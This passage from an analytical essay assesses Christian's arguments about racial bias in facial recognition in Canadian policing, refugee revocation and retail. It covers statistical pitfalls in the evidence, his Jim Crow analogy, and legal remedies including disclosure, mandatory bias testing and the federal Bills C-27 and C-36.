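Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a bad facial recognition match are Black. We can't work out from this how much more often the software misidentifies Black people, because we don't know how many searches police ran for each group. Detroit's population is about 78 per cent Black. If searches there reflected the population, and the software made errors equally often for everyone, the chance that three wrongly arrested people would all be Black is 0.78³, or about 47 per cent. The three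 Detroit cases are therefore weak evidence that the software is biased, although they are very good evidence that police relied on bad matches.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A wrongful arrest tends to become public when the person has an alibi, finds a lawyer and learns that police used facial recognition. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge, or never learns of the search, won't be counted. Killinger was arrested a month after Christian's article appeared, but his arrest became widely known only after he sued.

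The refugee cases have the same problem, and there is also another explanation for why the people in them are Black. Many Somalis have no official identity documents because Somalia went without a functioning government for years after 1991, and the Canadian government suspected some claimants of being Kenyan students. Officials who investigate Somali claimants will produce cases about Black people whatever method they use. To find out whether the method is biased, we would need to know how many claimants' photographs officials checked, how many matches they found, and how many of those matches were wrong.

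### What 81 per cent means

Christian also notes that 81 per cent of the people flagged by the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in London were reportedly not the people the police wanted. The figure comes from Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's independent review of six test deployments between 2016 and 2019. They could verify only eight of 42 matches (19 per cent) as correct, and headlines reported the remaining 81 per cent.

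This is the share of *alerts* that were not verified as correct. A false positive rate is the share of people *not on the watchlist* whom the system flags, and it can be very low even when most alerts are wrong. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and two of them are on the watchlist. If the system flags both, and also flags one in every thousand of the others, it will produce about 12 alerts, of which about 10 are wrong. About 83 per cent of the alerts are then false, but the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent.

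The London figure is still useful to anyone deciding how far an officer should trust an alert. It provides no evidence about racial bias, because it isn't broken down by race, and Christian cites it as evidence of error in general. To measure bias, researchers would have to record how many people of each race walked past the cameras and how many of them the system wrongly flagged.

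## Algorithmic racism and the legal remedies Christian proposes

In Christian's view, a decision can be racist even if nobody involved in it is prejudiced. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Racism and the Canadian Criminal Justice System* (Christian, 2020) defined algorithmic racism as "systemic, race-based bias arising from the use of AI-powered tools" in decisions, with unfair outcomes for people of a particular race. The definition doesn't mention intent. The University of Calgary's *Researcher explores ways to improve AI-based decision making in justice system* (2021) similarly explained how a machine can be racist by pointing to biased data and unfair outcomes. This view is consistent with Canadian discrimination law, which has not required proof of intent since a Supreme Court ruling in 1985.

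Christian developed the idea of algorithmic racism in relation to software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Such software may learn from records of "carding", the police practice of stopping people and recording their details, which critics say disproportionately targeted young Black and Indigenous people. Those records reflect past discrimination, and the software can repeat it. With facial recognition, the problem is usually too few photographs of some groups. The term covers both problems, but they need different solutions. More photographs of Black women might improve a facial recognition system, but more carding records would probably make a prediction tool worse.

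Christian draws on critical race theory, a school of legal scholarship that treats racism as endemic in society and argues that colour-blind rules can conceal it. He thinks people trust software because they assume it is neutral. He also cites "anchoring", the tendency to rely on whatever information is at hand and overlook its flaws. This tendency is a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch every false match.

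The definition doesn't specify what makes an outcome unfair. An outcome might be unfair because the error rate is higher for one group, or because officials investigate one group more than others, even if every match is correct. The definition also applies only where someone used an AI tool, and *AB* is the only one of Christian's main refugee cases in which that is clear.

### The comparison with Jim Crow

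Christian's *McGill Law Journal* article takes its main title from *The New Jim Crow*, in which the American legal scholar Michelle Alexander argued that mass imprisonment keeps many Black Americans in a second-class position through laws that don't mention race. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin adapted the phrase to "the New Jim Code", meaning technology that reproduces old inequalities while appearing objective. Christian applies Benjamin's idea, which is closer to his subject, to Canadian refugee law.

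Christian begins with exclusion. Jim Crow laws kept Black people out of schools and restaurants, or confined them to the worst seats on buses. Canada had segregation too, and he cites Viola Desmond, whom police arrested in 1946 for sitting in the whites-only part of a Nova Scotia theatre. He argues that facial recognition could exclude people from any benefit that depends on the software recognizing them. Someone denied refugee protection this way could face deportation, with effects that last for years.

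This argument is about false negatives, but the refugee cases involve alleged false positives, for which the evidence of racial gaps is much stronger. Christian could easily fix the argument, because a false positive can also cause a refugee to lose their status.

Christian also argues that both Jim Crow and facial recognition perpetuate discrimination. He concedes that Jim Crow was deliberate and that bias in facial recognition mostly isn't, but says that both lead to "the same end result". I think that goes too far. Segregation laws applied to every Black person in the places that had them, whereas a false match harms particular people. A better product or a higher threshold can also make false matches much rarer, but no technical adjustment could have made segregation fair.

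Finally, Christian argues that facial recognition is becoming normal, both legally and socially. Officials make it seem legitimate by quietly using it, and people get used to it by unlocking their phones. He borrows Evan Selinger and Judy Rhee's term "favourably disposed normalization" for the point at which people come to see surveillance as a benefit. The social claim is plausible, but the legal one is weaker, because the US Supreme Court upheld segregation in 1896, whereas Canada's Federal Court has overturned several refugee revocations that rested on poorly explained photo comparisons.

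The comparison has a more basic problem, because segregation did not depend on misidentifying anyone. In a footnote, Christian cites Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. This worked because the software recognized them correctly. A government that wanted to exclude a racial group would also want accurate software. The comparison therefore works better as a warning about surveillance than as a complaint about error rates.

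### Disclosure and a chance to answer

None of Christian's remedies depends on the Jim Crow comparison. His best-developed remedy is for officials to tell people when facial recognition contributed to a decision and let them challenge it.

The reasoning starts from procedural fairness. Canadian law requires more of it when a decision has more serious consequences, so a refugee who may face deportation should get more than someone applying for a visitor's visa. A decision-maker who relies on outside evidence must also disclose it and let the person affected respond. Following a 2018 report by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill, Christian applies this rule to the output of AI tools.

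Christian cites *May v. Ferndale Institution*, a 2005 Supreme Court of Canada case, to answer officials who may claim that the software is a trade secret. In that case, the prison service had moved prisoners from minimum to medium security with the help of a computerized scale. The prisoners knew which factors counted but not how the scale weighted them. The service refused to give them the scoring matrix, and the court held that this was a major breach of procedural fairness.

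In *CBSA Border Surveillance*, Christian applied the ruling to ReportIn, the border agency's reporting app, whose algorithm the agency had called a trade secret. He wrote that the ruling gives people a right to proprietary information when they challenge government decisions made with software. That reading is broader than the decision itself. The prison service was withholding its own scoring method, so the court did not have to weigh a private company's trade secrets, and it relied partly on a statute about disclosure to prisoners.

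The principle still applies well, since a refugee can't rebut a match without knowing how officials made it. But the equivalent of a scoring matrix would be of little use, because a neural network contains millions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader. A refugee would find it more helpful to know the product's name and version, the similarity score, the threshold, the size of the database and which other faces the search returned. Officials could disclose all of this without revealing the source code. Christian doesn't list these details, though doing so would make his proposal much easier to apply.

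### Corroboration and a moratorium

Christian suggests in a footnote that a decision-maker could account for bias by giving a match little or no weight, or by looking for other evidence. In his 2020 essay, he similarly says that judges should treat a risk score as one factor among many and feel free to ignore it.

The value of the other evidence depends on how independent it is of the match. Suppose a match has an even chance of being right, and officials then find a travel record that is ten times as likely to exist if the match is right as if it is wrong. The chance that the match is right rises to about 91 per cent. A panel member's opinion that the two faces look alike, as in *AB*, would raise it much less because that opinion is not independent. Christian doesn't discuss what should count as corroboration, so this remedy is incomplete.

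He is also tentative about a moratorium. The McGill article says that his approach "could entail" suspending facial recognition in vital immigration processes, such as refugee revocation, until policy and practice guarantee transparency, justice and equality. It doesn't say who would decide when those conditions had been met. To help someone in AB's position, whose match came from Ontario's transport ministry, a moratorium would also have to cover matches from other governments. Because the border agency denies using the technology in immigration enforcement, someone outside the agency would need the power to check.

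### Testing for bias before use

A person facing deportation can hardly test the government's software, so it would be much fairer to make the government test it first. An English case that Christian cites shows how such a duty can work.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Edward Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the use unlawful for three reasons:

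- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate because it had failed to deal with that problem.
- The force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It had never tried to establish, through its own checks or independent ones, that the software did not have an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

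The court did not find that the software was biased. It held that the manufacturer's decision to keep details of its training data confidential did not excuse the force from its own duty, and that having officers check each match was not enough to meet that duty. The court rejected Bridges's separate argument that the use was disproportionate, so the ruling was not a ban.

In this case, the court found that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was racially biased. Christian summarizes this as a failure to sufficiently mitigate the risk of racial bias, but the more exact finding supports his argument better, because it means a claimant can win without proving that the software is biased. The 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory is an example of the evidence a force can gather to meet its duty to check for bias.

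The nearest Canadian equivalent is probably *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), which Christian also cites. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged psychological and risk assessment tools that researchers had developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, because it had long known of concerns about the tools without properly investigating them. The court rejected Ewert's claims under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights.

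Christian uses *Ewert* to argue that a tool trained on one cultural group will probably be less accurate for another. The ruling supports mandatory testing more directly, since the court did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners. But the statute in that case applies only to the prison service, so a refugee would need a court to find a similar duty elsewhere.

Christian also wants training data to represent everyone, but he doesn't say how developers should get it or how much they would need. Klare and colleagues found that retraining narrowed the gap for Black faces without closing it. Collecting many more photographs of Black people could create a privacy problem, particularly if companies take them from the internet without consent. A duty to test avoids much of this difficulty, because it applies whatever the cause of the bias.

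### Watchlists and notice

In *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Retail Industry*, Christian argued that British Columbia's privacy commissioner should have examined the race and sex of people on the Canadian Tire stores' watchlists. He also wanted the commissioner to make the stores tell those people that their information had been collected unlawfully and had since been destroyed.

False matches usually involve people of the same race and sex, so a watchlist with many Black women on it exposes more Black female customers to a false match. But a regulator couldn't tell from the watchlist's make-up alone whether the software is biased. The regulator would also need the number of false matches and the number of customers scanned in each group.

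The stores might have found it difficult to notify people. They dismantled their systems when they learned of the investigation, and they may not have had names or addresses for people they knew only from security footage. Requiring stores to preserve the records until the regulator had seen them would help with both proposals, though they would keep unlawfully collected data for longer.

### What Canadian law requires now

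Christian wanted Parliament to pass an AI law that dealt specifically with racial bias. In *Bill C-27, Artificial Intelligence Technology and Racial Bias* (2024), he told the House of Commons industry committee that the government's bill did not even acknowledge the harm AI does to Black people and other racial minorities. He also complained that the committee had held more than 20 meetings without properly considering the subject.

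His description of the bill was too harsh. Its AI section would have required companies to reduce the risk of "biased output" from high-impact systems, and it defined that term by reference to the Canadian Human Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination on grounds including race. Biometric Update's *Canada's proposed new data privacy rules tackle biometrics bias, illegal training data* described the bill in the same way. However, Christian was right to object in the McGill article that the AI section did not cover the government, so it would not have helped the refugees he writes about.

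The Canadian Civil Liberties Association also complained that the bill did not explicitly define biometric identifiers as sensitive and had too many exemptions, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian privacy advocates say bill prizes profit over biometrics protections*. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* reports that the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

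The government introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, in June 2026. It has no equivalent of C-27's AI section, but it too would make organizations disclose their use of automated decision systems, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*, organizations would have to describe these systems in general terms in their public privacy policies and explain automated decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. That could help a customer banned from a shop after a facial recognition match, if a ban counts as significant enough.

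But the bill applies to commercial activity and some employers (Hicks Morley, *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026), so it too would not apply to refugee decisions. Morin's *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* (2026) reported that members of Parliament were only beginning to study it at the start of December. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that it will not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

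The federal Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess an automated decision system's impact, test it for unintended bias and notify the people affected. Christian's remark that there is no regulatory framework for facial recognition's biases therefore needs some qualification. But the directive is an internal policy, not a statute, and it is unclear whether it covers an officer who only uses a face search to find a lead.

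The Privacy Commissioner also published guidance on biometrics for businesses and public institutions in 2025, but such guidance has limited force. Leenus and Klein point out in *Biometric promises, regulatory gaps* that the federal privacy law for businesses doesn't explicitly classify biometric data as sensitive or require a privacy assessment before a company uses facial recognition. The law for government is weak too. The commissioner found that the federal police had used Clearview AI unlawfully but could not order them to delete the data. Quebec is stricter and requires a privacy assessment, opt-in consent and notice to the regulator before an organization creates a biometric database.

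The most ambitious recent proposals concern criminal justice in Ontario. The Law Commission of Ontario, which advises on legal reform, published 29 recommendations in October 2026. Its *Project Overview* lists provincial AI legislation, a public registry of AI systems, a supervisory body and special rules for AI evidence. CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reported in November that the commission had heard from more than 1,400 people. Christian co-wrote one of the project's earlier papers, *AI and Risk Assessment* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025). The rules on evidence come close to what he wants for refugees, but a province can't impose them on a federal refugee tribunal.

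### Abolition, moratorium or regulation

Some critics would go much further than Christian. Sarah Hamid, who campaigns against policing technology, considers facial recognition inherently oppressive and argues that people help to improve it even by unlocking their phones. Christian says this view "might seem extreme" and does not support complete abolition. But he shares Hamid's worry that familiar uses of the technology make other uses seem acceptable.

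Supporters of regulated use think some benefits of facial recognition are worth keeping. The House of Commons ETHI Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* records that Daniel Therrien, a former privacy commissioner, accepted its use to find missing children and identify people of concern at the border. Owen Larter of Microsoft described a headset that helps blind people recognize acquaintances who have agreed to take part. Leenus and Klein also favour regulation, including independent audits of accuracy across demographic groups.

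Christian's position falls between these camps and varies with how the technology is used. He calls it too intrusive for shops and tells them to find other ways to stop theft, which is nearly a call for a ban. He suggests a possible moratorium on its use in revoking refugee status, and he has helped write guidelines for its use by police.

The strongest objection to Christian's focus on bias comes from people who share many of his concerns. Cynthia Khoo, a researcher at Georgetown Law and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the ethics committee in 2022 that removing all bias would leave an equal or greater threat to rights. Facial recognition could end anonymity in public and discourage people from protesting, and stalkers could use it to follow women. Khoo wanted a national moratorium on police use unless the technology proved reliable, necessary and proportionate. Brenda McPhail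 of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that better accuracy could make discrimination worse, because police already watch some racial groups more closely and could then target them more precisely.

Christian partly answers this objection. Christian wrote that facial recognition in shops threatens everyone's privacy, regardless of race, and that a few shoplifters don't justify scanning thousands of innocent customers. Christian also warned that if the border agency could track people awaiting deportation, other departments might track people who receive unemployment benefits. These arguments would hold even if the software made no mistakes. But better training data and bias tests would do nothing about either problem, and disclosure after a match would do little. Khoo's test of necessity and proportionality would add a way to refuse even a system that works.

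Christian ends the McGill article by calling for a "technological civil rights movement", which would campaign for ethical AI and for people's right to challenge decisions made with it. This is the vaguest of his proposals, with no organization or plan behind it. Canada already has a similar but small effort, the Right2YourFace Coalition, which includes the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and campaigned against Bill C-27.
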